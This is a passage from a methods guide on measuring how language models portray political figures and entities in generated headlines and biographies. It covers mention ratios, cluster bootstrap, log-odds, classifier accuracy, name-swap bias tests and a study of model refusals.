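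Models from different developers are not necessarily independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. All these results concern right and wrong answers, and the models might be more or less alike in the names they put in headlines. Averaging by family is still a sensible precaution, but seven families probably provide less information than seven independent sources would.

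### A habit that every model shares

If all four models doubled their mentions of Halloran, the counts would be 400, 200, 120 and 80, and every ratio would stay the same. Dividing by the cross-model average cancels anything that all the models do to the same degree.

An outside baseline can show a tendency that all the models share, which the panel average hides. Suppose British newspapers name Halloran in 20 of every 1,000 headlines about the tax. All four models name him more often than that, and even D, with a mention ratio of 0.4, names him twice as often. A researcher with only the panel average would have reported that D plays the minister down. Studies that count an omission only when most of the panel names the entity have the same weakness.

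Researchers disagree about whether models in general are alike enough for this to matter. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request will always look similar. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is hard to say how much the models share beyond what the request itself imposes. The objection also applies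 to headlines, since any writer asked for headlines about a sugar tax will probably mention sugar.

### Ten headlines from one answer

A model produces somewhat different counts each time it answers the same request, so part of any gap between two models is chance. The usual formulas for estimating that part assume that each headline was generated independently. Bang and colleagues requested ten headlines at a time, so their headlines don't meet that assumption.

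The within-list correlation measures how far headlines from one list go together. It is 0 if knowing that one headline names Halloran gives no clue about the other nine, and 1 if either all ten name him or none do. With n headlines in lists of k and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent headlines that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 headlines in lists of ten, an invented correlation of 0.2 between headlines in the same list gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / 2.8, or about 357. Margins of error grow by a factor of the square root of 2.8, or about 1.67. If each headline names Halloran at most once, a 95% interval for A's 200 mentions runs from about 175 to 225 assuming independent headlines, and from about 158 to 242 with the correction.

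The correction can change the conclusion. Model C named Halloran 60 times and model D did so 40 times. If the headlines are treated as independent, the gap is 2.05 standard errors, just past the 1.96 that researchers usually require at the 5% level. With the correction, the gap is 1.23 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests of language models where several questions are about one passage of text. On one reading test, the correct margin of error was about three times the naive one, but on another it was only 10% larger, so researchers have to estimate the correlation from their own data. The correlation can also be negative, because a model may avoid repeating itself within a list. If it named Halloran in exactly two headlines out of every ten, its total would be 200 every time, and the naive interval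 would be too wide.

### Resampling whole lists

The mention ratio has a further complication, which is that A's headlines appear both above and below the line of the fraction. Miller considers it unnecessary to estimate errors by resampling for a plain average, but makes an exception for complicated estimates and sampling schemes, and a ratio from lists is both. The method that fits is the cluster bootstrap:

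1. From each model's 100 lists, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some lists come up twice and others not at all. Keep all ten headlines of each list together.
2. Count the mentions of Halloran in the new set for every model, and work out the average and the ratios again.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of A's ratios.

The method includes or excludes each list as a whole, so it accounts for within-list correlation without a separate calculation. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval for A's ratio of 2.0 would be roughly 1.7 to 2.3.

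Geographers have long used a similar fraction, the location quotient, which divides a region's rate of something by the rate for the whole country, region included. In *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter*, Beyene and Moineddin (2005) criticize the usual practice of reporting it without a confidence interval. They tested three formulas for calculating one. With thousands of people per region, the three agreed closely. With 50 to 80 people per region and rare events, two of the formulas gave lower limits below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of counts. The third stayed positive but was too narrow in at least one case, giving 0.30 to 1.10 where simulations had shown a range of 0 to 1.69. Entity counts for rarely mentioned people are also small, so intervals for their ratios to the cross-model average can fail in the same ways.

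The bootstrap has its own weakness with rare names. E never mentioned Halloran, so every resample of E's lists also contains zero mentions, and the resulting interval of zero to zero understates the uncertainty. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in n independent trials at 3/n. With 357 effective headlines, E could have a true rate of about 8 mentions per 1,000 headlines and still have produced none.

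These intervals also cover only the chance variation from giving the same models the same request again. Tieman and Markou resampled whole models instead, to see how far their result depended on the particular models in the study. That works better with 38 models than with four. Neither kind of resampling shows the effect of rewording the request. In studies with several topics, some topics produce more names than others from any model, so it is useful to follow Miller's advice on paired comparisons and analyse the difference between two models' counts on each topic.

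### Many names, and only the top ten

A study that counts ten entities for each of eleven models on each of fourteen topics makes 1,540 comparisons with a cross-model average. If the models did not really differ and the researchers tested each comparison at the 5% level, about 77 would come out as significant by chance. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) warned in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that multiple comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions when researchers evaluate language software on many datasets.

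The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,540 tests, a gap must be about 4.2 standard errors wide instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the reported findings. The researcher sorts the p-values (each the probability of getting a gap at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/N, the second with 5% × 2/N and so on, where N is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.300, two pass Bonferroni and three pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Mention ratios are dependent, since one model's high ratio lowers the others, and the procedure's usual guarantee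 does not cover every kind of dependence. A stricter version exists for such cases.

Many studies, including Bang and colleagues', look only at the ten entities each model names most. This makes the results readable but distorts them. Suppose D's tenth most frequent entity has 45 mentions. Halloran, with 40, doesn't make D's top ten. If the researchers record this as zero, the average falls to 90 and A's ratio rises to 2.22. If they treat D as missing, the average of the other three is 120 and A's ratio falls to 1.67. To get the correct ratio of 2.0, they need to count Halloran in all of D's headlines.

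An entity also gets into a model's top ten partly by luck, so its count there is on average a little too high. A model's own top ten can also never include entities the model leaves out. It is better to draw up one list of entities for the whole panel, either in advance or from the pooled headlines, and count every entity on it in every model. Researchers who want to choose entities from the data can use half of the headline lists to choose them and the other half to measure them.

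### Log-odds for rare names

Suppose A also names Ombury, an invented town with a soft drinks factory, three times, and no other model names it. Ombury's mention ratio for A is 4.0, the highest possible, so a table sorted by ratio would put it above Halloran at 2.0. Three headlines are too few to justify that ranking. A minimum count, such as ten mentions, would remove Ombury, but names with eleven mentions would have the same problem.

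Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, met the same difficulty when they compared the words of Democratic and Republican senators in speeches about abortion. Differences in raw counts marked "the" and "of" as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more. Ratios favoured odd words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the figure for "April" was 7.4. Their solution, which also works for entities, is to compare the odds of a word in two sets of texts, with some imaginary counts added to steady the result, and then divide the result by its uncertainty.

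To apply it to A, we assume that each model's 1,000 headlines contain 2,000 entity mentions in total. Halloran accounts for 200 of A's 2,000 mentions and 200 of the other three models' combined 6,000.

The first step is to add the imaginary counts, called a Dirichlet prior after the probability distribution behind them. They represent what one would expect before seeing A's headlines. Monroe and colleagues recommend making them proportional to how common each word is in general. Halloran accounts for 400 of the panel's 8,000 entity mentions, or 5%, so a prior worth 200 mentions adds 10 for Halloran and 190 for everything else, both to A's counts and to the other models' counts.

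The next step is to work out the odds, which are the mentions of Halloran divided by the mentions of everything else. If y is the count for Halloran, n the total, α the imaginary mentions of Halloran and α₀ all the imaginary mentions, the odds are

(y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α)

The odds are 210 / 1,990 for A and 210 / 5,990 for the others, so A's odds are about 3.0 times as high. Without the prior's imaginary counts they would have been 3.2 times as high, so the prior pulls the estimate slightly towards no difference. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.10. Taking the logarithm puts twice the odds and half the odds equally far from zero.

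Finally, the uncertainty. The variance of the log-odds ratio is approximately

1 / (y + α) + 1 / (y′ + α)

where y′ is the count for the other models. Here it is 1/210 + 1/210, and its square root is 0.098. Dividing 1.10 by 0.098 gives a z-score of 11.3, which means that the difference is 11.3 standard errors from zero.

For Ombury the log-odds ratio is 4.75, far larger than Halloran's. But the name is so rare that the prior adds only 0.075 mentions, and the variance is 1/3.075 + 1/0.075, or about 13.7. The z-score is 1.3, below the usual threshold. Ranking by z-score therefore moves Ombury down the table without a minimum count.

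| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Halloran | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Mention ratio | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratio to the average of the other three | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| z-score | 11.3 | 0 | −4.6 | −6.7 |
| z-score with correction for lists | 6.7 | 0 | −2.7 | −4.0 |

The last row is necessary because Monroe and colleagues' formula treats every mention as an independent draw, but mentions within the same list of ten are correlated. Dividing by 1.67 adjusts for this correlation of 0.2. In a study with 1,540 comparisons, only A's result of these four would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 4.2.

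The z-score helps to decide which names deserve attention, but it should not replace the ratio, which shows how large the difference is. The z-score grows with the amount of text, so a study with ten times as many headlines would give much higher z-scores even if the models mentioned each name at the same rates. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no clear line between words that matter and words that don't.

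The researcher also chooses the size of the prior, which matters most for names that a model never uses. The variance formula assumes that real counts far outnumber the prior's imaginary ones, which is not true of E's zero mentions of Halloran. With E in the panel, a prior of 200 mentions gives E a z-score of −7.5, and a prior of 20 gives −4.4. Both scores show that Halloran is rarer in E's headlines, but a researcher should not rely on the exact figure.

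### Longer texts and repeated names

The example so far assumes that every model wrote 1,000 headlines of about the same length. If A's headlines averaged 20 words and B's ten, A's 200 mentions and B's 100 would both come to 10 per 1,000 words, and A would only seem to emphasize Halloran because it wrote more. Length differs little between models for most headlines but can differ a lot for articles and chatbot answers. Some researchers control length in the request. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, for example, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for one-line news summaries of about 100 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

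Dividing by the number of words can mislead too. If a 400-word article and an 800-word article each mention Halloran once, his rate is 2.5 mentions per 1,000 words in the first and 1.25 in the second. A third option is to divide by all entity mentions, as Nadeem and colleagues did and as the log-odds method does in effect. This suits models that name few people or places, such as Yi-chat 34B with its essay-like titles. If D's headlines contained only 800 entity mentions instead of 2,000, Halloran's 40 would be 5% of them, the same share as in B's headlines.

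Researchers must also decide whether to count mentions or texts that contain a mention. Suppose two models write the same number of articles. One names a person five times in each of 40 articles, and the other names the person once in each of 200. Both total 200 mentions, but a reader who picks an article at random is five times as likely to see the name in the second model's articles. Counting texts also stops a few repetitive ones from dominating the total. Mentions are the better measure of how prominent someone is within a text. In headlines the two counts will be almost equal, since a headline rarely repeats a name.

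The choice of what to count can matter a lot when answers contain lists. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and got 750 answers, of which 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. They measured variety as the number of equally common metaphors that would be as diverse as the mixture they found. The result was 6.23 when they counted every metaphor in every answer, but 1.86 among the answers that gave only one. Most of the apparent variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors.

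### What to report

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside every score. For Halloran, the equivalent would be "Model A named him 200 times in 1,000 headlines (100 lists of ten), 3.0 times the average of the other three models, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 4.1." Under the checklist printed with *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), authors should also state how they calculated their error bars and which sources of variation these cover. Here, they would state whether they resampled headlines, lists or models.

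For others to check the result, they also need:

- the exact request, the model versions, the dates and the sampling settings
- the members of the panel, which of them belong to one family, and whether each model's own count is in its baseline
- how the researchers chose the entities, which spellings they merged, and how many comparisons they made in total
- whether the figures are mentions or texts, and what they are divided by
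- the size and source of the prior, if they used log-odds

The most useful item is a file with the count of every entity for every model and list, including zeros. A reader can use it to remove a sibling model, change the baseline or rerun the bootstrap in minutes. The ratios 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 alone don't show whether Halloran appeared 200 times or 20 in A's output.

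## How accurate the entity, frame and sentiment classifiers are

The software that produces the counts misses some names and sometimes assigns the wrong frame or sentiment, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. Errors that are equally common in every model's text do little harm, because much of the error cancels out when researchers compare the models. But errors that affect one model's text or one politician more than others can make coverage appear to differ when it doesn't.

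### Finding the names

Researchers usually report the accuracy of NER software as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reported names that are correct, and recall is the share of the real names that the software finds. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*bert-large-NER*, dslim's documentation for a version of BERT further trained on the CoNLL-2003 data, reports a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 92.3%, for an F1 of 91.7. Bang and colleagues used software of this kind. At these rates, the BERT model would find 923 of the names in a text with 1,000 and report another 89 that were wrong. The total of 1,012 is close to the truth, but the count for one particular name could be far too low if most of the 77 missed mentions belong to it.

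In the test, a name is correct only if the software gets both its exact boundaries and its type right, so some errors don't affect entity counts. If the software labels the Treasury as a place, its test score drops, but the Treasury's count stays the same as long as the researcher ignores types.

In other ways, the test is easier than finding entities in generated headlines. It consists of 231 Reuters articles from the 1990s, and the training examples came from the same news agency and period. dslim warns that the software may not work as well on other kinds of text. Many generated headlines capitalise every main word, so capital letters no longer help to pick out names. This may be why Bang and colleagues' software counted "International Perspectives" as an entity.

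The models in that study also capitalized headlines differently. The printed headlines from LLaMA2-chat have capitals throughout, but Jais wrote "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage" in sentence case. If the software found 95% of the mentions of the Treasury in one style and 80% in the other, two models that each named the Treasury 100 times, one in each style, would have counts of 95 and 80.

Accuracy also depends on the collection of texts. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists an F1 of 91.7 for a BERT tagger on CoNLL-2003 and 89.2 on OntoNotes 5.0, which has more genres and entity types. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that the researchers only prompted, scored 90.0 on the first and 81.7 on the second.

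Accuracy depends more on the type of entity. On financial news, *Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports BERT scores of 0.97 for people, 0.87 for places and 0.83 for organisations. In one round of tests, none of six general-purpose language models scored above 0.73 on organisations. A count of mentions of Halloran is therefore probably more reliable than a count of mentions of the Treasury.

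Some of the language models' mistakes in that study are plain errors, such as missing "NYSE" or labelling "German car makers" as an organisation. Others depend on the definition of an entity. The financial scheme doesn't treat "British" as an entity, so labelling it as a place was wrong, but CoNLL-2003 counts such adjectives as miscellaneous entities.

### One person under several names

Even if the software finds every name, it can split one person's count when the wording varies. In this invented example, two language models each refer to Donald Trump 200 times.

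| Wording | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| "Donald Trump" | 60 | 150 |
| "Trump" | 90 | 30 |
| "the president" | 50 | 20 |
| All references | 200 | 200 |

A researcher who counts only "Donald Trump" will conclude that Model G mentions him two and a half times as often. Counting "Trump" as well brings the totals to 150 and 180, still a gap of 20%. The remaining gap comes from "the president", which NER software doesn't tag because it isn't a name.

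Merging by surname also creates errors, since "Trump" may be part of "Melania Trump" or "Trump Tower". Counting every "the president" as Donald Trump would add more, because in a headline about France the phrase refers to someone else.

The problem is worse in languages that change the endings of names. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose news collection includes Russian and Bulgarian, counted entities by exact spelling and found that 74% appeared only once. They note that the figure isn't adjusted for grammatical forms, name variants or differences between languages, so many single mentions probably refer to people who appear elsewhere.

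Name linking, usually called entity linking, deals with much of this by using the surrounding words to match each name to an entry in a reference database, such as Wikidata. "Trump" and "Donald Trump" get the same identifier, and Melania Trump gets another. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) used a tagger called FLAIR to find names in a large news collection and a linker called mGENRE to identify them, in order to count how often the news mentioned each politician.

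Linking names to database entries misses mentions such as "the president". Counting those requires another program that works out which expressions refer to the same person. Linking also depends on who is in the database. If a model invents an official for a made-up headline, the linker will either find no entry or attach the name to a real person who shares it.

### A language model compared with GDELT

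A language model can find names and standardise them in one step. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) tried this with Gemma 4, an open Google model, on 8,358 Albanian news articles from April 2026. They asked the model for each name as it appeared in the article and in a standard English form. They had no expert-labelled Albanian articles to test it on, so they compared the results with GDELT, a database that automatically labels news from around the world.

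The comparison between Gemma and GDELT covered only people, in 690 articles. Gemma listed 1,860 people and GDELT listed 799, with about 562 in common. If we treat GDELT's list as correct, Gemma has a precision of 30.2%, a recall of 70.3% and an F1 of 42.3%.

These figures are far below 91.7, but they measure agreement with GDELT, which Hoxha and Qirici point out is another automatic system and not a gold standard. The roughly 1,300 people only Gemma listed could be real people GDELT missed, mistakes by Gemma, or people GDELT listed under another spelling. Hoxha and Qirici treat the extra names as useful but say they need manual checking. The comparison shows that two automatic systems can disagree about most of the people in the same articles. Reading a few dozen of those articles would show which system was right more often.

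Missing output may be a bigger problem, because Gemma returned at least one entity for only 40% of the articles. The team had capped its answers at 250 tokens, and a long list of names in two forms could easily exceed that. If the cap was the cause, articles with many names were the most likely to be missing, and people who usually appear in such articles would be undercounted.

### Seven frames in news about mpox

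Frame classifiers are harder to test than entity classifiers because people disagree more about the correct labels. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox). Two team members read 100 of the relevant articles and defined seven frames specific to the outbreak.

They then labelled 100 articles separately, marking every frame that appeared at least once. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled the articles again. The first author's final labels served as the reference for evaluating the software. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each frame. Both language models were used zero-shot, with written instructions but no training on labelled articles.

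| Frame | Share of articles | Humans, round 1 | Humans, round 2 | GPT-OSS-20B | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
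| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Claude's average of 0.63 is slightly higher than the 0.57 the two human coders scored in their first round, but well below the 0.84 they reached after discussion. The comparison somewhat favours the coders because they had written the definitions together. A newcomer with the same instructions might do no better than Claude. Newer models may do better than these two, which date from 2025.

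The frames that the coders found hardest at first were also hard for the models. Discussion raised the coders' agreement on the broader health issues frame from 0.46 to 0.84. Kunjar and colleagues tried to give the models a similar benefit through human feedback and, for the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, through training on 400 labelled articles. Neither helped much, and training raised Llama's average kappa only from 0.46 to 0.48.

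Larger models did not always score higher. On the sexual stigma and transmission frame, a simple program that counts words and ignores their order scored 0.55, above both models in the table. Kunjar and colleagues attribute this to the frame's recognisable vocabulary and the large number of training examples. The test had only 100 articles, so a single disagreement can noticeably change the score for a rare frame. Claude's 0.95 for racial disparities reflects one disagreement, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.90.

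Reporting only the percentage of matching labels can make a frame classifier look better than it is. On average, each frame was absent from 80% of the mpox articles, so a program that always answered "absent" would match the answer key 80% of the time, the same as GPT-OSS. But that program's kappa would be 0, compared with 0.52 for GPT-OSS.

The open models also found too many frames, which matters for comparisons because false positives make texts look more alike. If t is the true share of articles with a frame, r the classifier's recall and f the share of articles without the frame that it wrongly marks, then

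measured share = t × r + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a classifier detects a frame in 90% of the articles that use it (r) and wrongly reports it in 15% of those that don't (f). If one model uses the frame in 10% of its articles and another in 20%, the measured shares would be 22.5% and 30%. The second model would seem to use the frame only a third more often, when it actually uses it twice as often. This effect could partly explain the similar frame profiles that Bang and colleagues found. Researchers can estimate r and f from expert labels for a sample of the texts and correct the shares.

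### American frames in Brazil

The mpox frames fit one outbreak. The fifteen general frame dimensions come from American news, so people and software may not be able to apply them to news from other countries.

People can mostly agree on how an article is framed. Daffara and colleagues hired two annotators to label 300 Brazilian articles, and the pair reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, higher than any the Media Frames Corpus achieved for the primary frame. The team cautions that the two discussed every batch together and often chose general labels, both of which raise agreement. Six frame dimensions, including morality and public opinion, came up fewer than 20 times each.

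Local knowledge also affected the labels. One article was about an increase in *bolsas*, the scholarships that the Brazilian government pays to students. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to them was a major issue and chose "policy prescription". The Portuguese annotator connected the word with the stock exchange and chose "economic".

A classifier based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa and trained on American articles labelled 67% of articles correctly in the Media Frames Corpus but only 53% in the Brazilian set. The real drop is probably larger, because a Brazilian label counted as correct if it matched either annotator's.

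GPT-4o, which had no training on the corpus, classified 46% of the American articles correctly and 59% of the Brazilian ones, the highest score of any model tested on the Brazilian set. Its labels also changed with the wording of the prompt. The labels from three versions of the prompt agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.69 on the American articles and 0.75 on the Brazilian ones.

The change of country does not explain all of these errors. Daffara and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less accurate on the American articles for the dimensions that the original American coders had disagreed about. They suspect that some definitions are vague, which would limit how much a better classifier could help. When two models differ on one of these dimensions, it is worth reading some of the texts before drawing a conclusion.

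### The same sentence with another politician's name

A sentiment classifier's errors can depend on who the target is. It may give a negative label to a sentence that is neutral about a politician because it associates the politician's name with bad news. Elbouanani and colleagues tested for this by putting different names into the same sentence, which should express the same attitude towards whoever is named. One of their examples is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict."

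They took 450 sentences from European news: 150 positive, 150 negative and 150 neutral. They left out sentences that would become false or absurd with another name, such as one calling Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF. Each sentence had a male and a female version in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

They put the names of 1,319 politicians into these, chosen to balance countries and political positions. Seven language models then classified the results: Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B and 72B, Llama 3-8B and 70B, Aya-Expanse-32B and GPT-4o-mini. Each model made 593,550 classifications in each language, for a total of nearly 25 million.

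To measure how much the names mattered, the team used entropy, which is zero when all the labels for a sentence are the same and rises as they become more mixed. If p is the share of names that get a particular label, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the three labels. The inconsistency of a model in one language is the average of H over all 450 sentences. Suppose a sentence gets a positive label with 80% of the names and a neutral label with 20%. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.72. An even split between the three labels would give the maximum, 1.58.

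The inconsistency score doesn't show the direction of a bias, so a model that rates left-wing politicians too negatively can score the same as one that does this to right-wing politicians. A model that labelled everything neutral would get a perfect score of zero despite being useless. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy and compared the average sentiment for politicians with different political positions.

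All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. Politicians on the left, centre-left and centre generally got more positive labels than average, and those on the right and far right got more negative ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages, and stronger in larger models. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3-70B showed a significant penalty for the far right, but Llama 3-8B did not.

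Aya, which was trained partly on machine translations of English text, had stronger biases than the other models in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. In English, GPT-4o-mini rated far-right politicians above right-wing ones, so ratings did not always change steadily from left to right. The published significance test results for GPT-4o-mini are identical in English and Chinese, so one set is probably a copying error.

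Some people had average scores well below zero. On a scale from −1 to +1, Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest scores were much closer to zero, with the anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone at +0.14 and John F. Kennedy at +0.13. The prompt may partly explain Le Pen's score, because one of the nine labelled examples it gave the models was a sentence about her marked "negative". Trump does not appear in the examples, so they can't explain his score.

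Not every change of label was necessarily a mistake. Human readers might also interpret a sentence differently if it were about Hitler instead of Kennedy, and the study has no human ratings of the swapped sentences for comparison. Either way, if a classifier's label depends on what it associates with a name, the results for a model's headlines will partly reflect the classifier.

### Fictional names

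To fix this, the team replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country, using names made up by GPT-4. This made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The differences between political positions largely disappeared, which suggests that they had come mainly from what the models had learned about the politicians.

Some bias remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names included "Vladimir". But the effects were small, since even the lowest score for a fictional name was only −0.057.

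Researchers could use the same method on generated headlines, but they would first need to find every reference to the politician, including surnames and titles, which depends on the name linking described above. Even with a fictional name, the classifier may recognise Trump if the headline mentions his party or his hotels. If it doesn't recognise him, it may miss an allusion that most readers would understand.

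The seven models in this test are general-purpose language models. Bang and colleagues used a smaller classifier trained on NewsMTSC, so the results don't show whether it had the same bias. Finding out would require a name-swap test of that classifier.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a much larger follow-up, found the same political pattern in 16 open models. It also tested countries and companies, which often appear in headlines. Sweden and Google scored well above average, and North Korea far below. Bias was again stronger in larger models, but weaker in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests.

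The bias also varied by task. Israel scored above average on three of the four tasks for countries but well below average on detecting breaches of international law. A correction for sentiment may therefore be wrong for another kind of label. The 2026 audit covered only classification, so it can't show whether a model that rates a politician harshly also writes harshly about them.

### How a biased classifier distorts a comparison

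An error that affects only one politician can make two models look different even if they describe everyone in the same way. Suppose that 20% of each model's mentions of any politician are really negative, but the classifier wrongly adds 10 percentage points for Halloran. It would report 30% for him and 20% for everyone else. One model gives Halloran 40% of its mentions of politicians, and the other gives him 10%. The overall negative shares would be

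0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 20% = 24%

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 20% = 21%

The first model appears 3 points more negative, but it differs only in how often it mentions Halloran. Averaging sentiment over all entities can hide this, because the average reflects both which entities a model names and the tone it uses.

Researchers can avoid this false gap by comparing the models on the same entity. For Halloran, both models have a measured share of 30%. If there were a real gap, with the first model describing him negatively in 25% of mentions instead of 20%, the measured shares would be 35% and 30%, and the 5-point difference would be correct. To compare overall tone, researchers can calculate the gap for each politician and then average the gaps, so that each politician has the same weight for both models.

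The error cancels completely only if it is the same size in both models' texts. Suppose the classifier marks one in eight of Halloran's positive or neutral mentions as negative. A true negative share of 20% in one model's texts would become 30%, but a true share of 60% in the other's would become only 65%, because fewer mentions are left to mislabel. The models would still be in the right order, but the measured gap between them would be 35 points instead of 40.

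A comparison of two politicians within one model has no such protection. If a study reports that a model's headlines are harsher on Halloran than on the opposition leader, the classifier's bias could account for the whole difference. The researchers can check by swapping the two names in the headlines, dropping any headlines that no longer make sense, and running the classifier again. If the opposition leader's headlines score as harsher with Halloran's name in them, the classifier is at least partly responsible.

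### Roles instead of polarity

The comparison with GDELT also included sentiment. Gemma and GDELT agreed on the sentiment label for 58.7% of 3,612 articles. Hoxha and Qirici asked for one label per article and applied it to every person the article named. The label therefore measures the article's overall tone rather than target sentiment, and can reveal little about how the article portrays a particular person.

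The labels also clashed with the numerical scores that Gemma gave alongside them. One website had ten labelled articles that mentioned the Albanian politician Edi Rama. All ten were labelled "negative", yet their average score was +0.19, where positive numbers mean favourable coverage.

An alternative is to label each entity's role as protagonist, antagonist or innocent, as Mahmoud and colleagues do. Annotators who applied these labels to 1,378 articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine had an agreement (alpha) of only 0.56.

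GPT-4o chose the right main role about 70% of the time, and a smaller model trained on the collection did so 75% of the time. With the 22 finer roles, their F1 scores were only 0.38 and 0.42. For now, an automatic comparison can probably support no more detail than the three main roles. A classifier could also associate certain politicians with the antagonist role regardless of the text, so role classifiers need the same name-swap test as sentiment classifiers.

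## Fourteen models describing the same political figures

To study what language models leave out, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures. They looked for people a model would not discuss and for facts that one model left out but most of the others included.

The answers are biographical descriptions, not news reports. The prompt names a person, so the models can't each choose a different story, which is an advantage over the headline study by Bang and colleagues. But a biography covers a whole life and mostly repeats long-settled facts, so the results are a weak guide to how the same models would report recent news, such as a minister's resignation.

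### The people, the models and the question

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues collected most of the answers in November and December 2024 for *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They started from Pantheon, a database of 88,937 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people who were born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). A popularity threshold, stricter for less political occupations, cut the list to 3,991. Noels and colleagues then kept only the politicians, military figures, diplomats, political scientists and social activists.

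These rules favour people who are famous worldwide. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the list has too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans. Only 57 of the 2,371 political figures were born in China. Dissidents who are little known outside their own country are unlikely to be on the list, though censors might care most about such people.

Noels and colleagues dropped the smallest models in the collection, which often failed to recognise people, and kept 13. They added a second version of Google's Gemini as the fourteenth. Buyl and colleagues had turned off every Gemini safety filter they could, but users of the app can't do this, so Noels and colleagues asked the questions again with the default filters and called this version Gemini (UI). The two versions are also different Gemini models, so the filters may not explain every difference between them.

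The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in each language the model supports. This produced 156,486 responses, exactly one per person for each of 66 combinations of model and language. One response is not enough to tell whether a model describes a person the same way consistently or did so by chance.

A language model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia summary. It marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations, which did not even roughly match the summary. Noels and colleagues excluded the hallucinations.

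Buyl and colleagues had used the same descriptions to measure something close to target sentiment. They showed each description to the model that had written it, in a new conversation, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. Because every model rated its own text, some of the gap may come from how the models rate rather than how they write. Buyl and colleagues accept that the models do not share a scale, and they decline to call the differences bias because that would require a neutral position to measure from.

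### Refusals

Noels and colleagues distinguish hard censorship, where a model gives no useful answer, from soft censorship, where it answers but leaves out something important. They use "censorship" loosely, because it is often impossible to assess whether anyone intended it. Similar terms can mean something else in other studies. For example, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues count evasive replies as "soft moderation" in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*.

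Hard censorship comes in three kinds:

- **Error refusals:** the service returns an error message instead of text.
- **Canned refusals:** the same denial appears word for word in answer to many different questions.
- **Generated refusals:** the model declines in words of its own.

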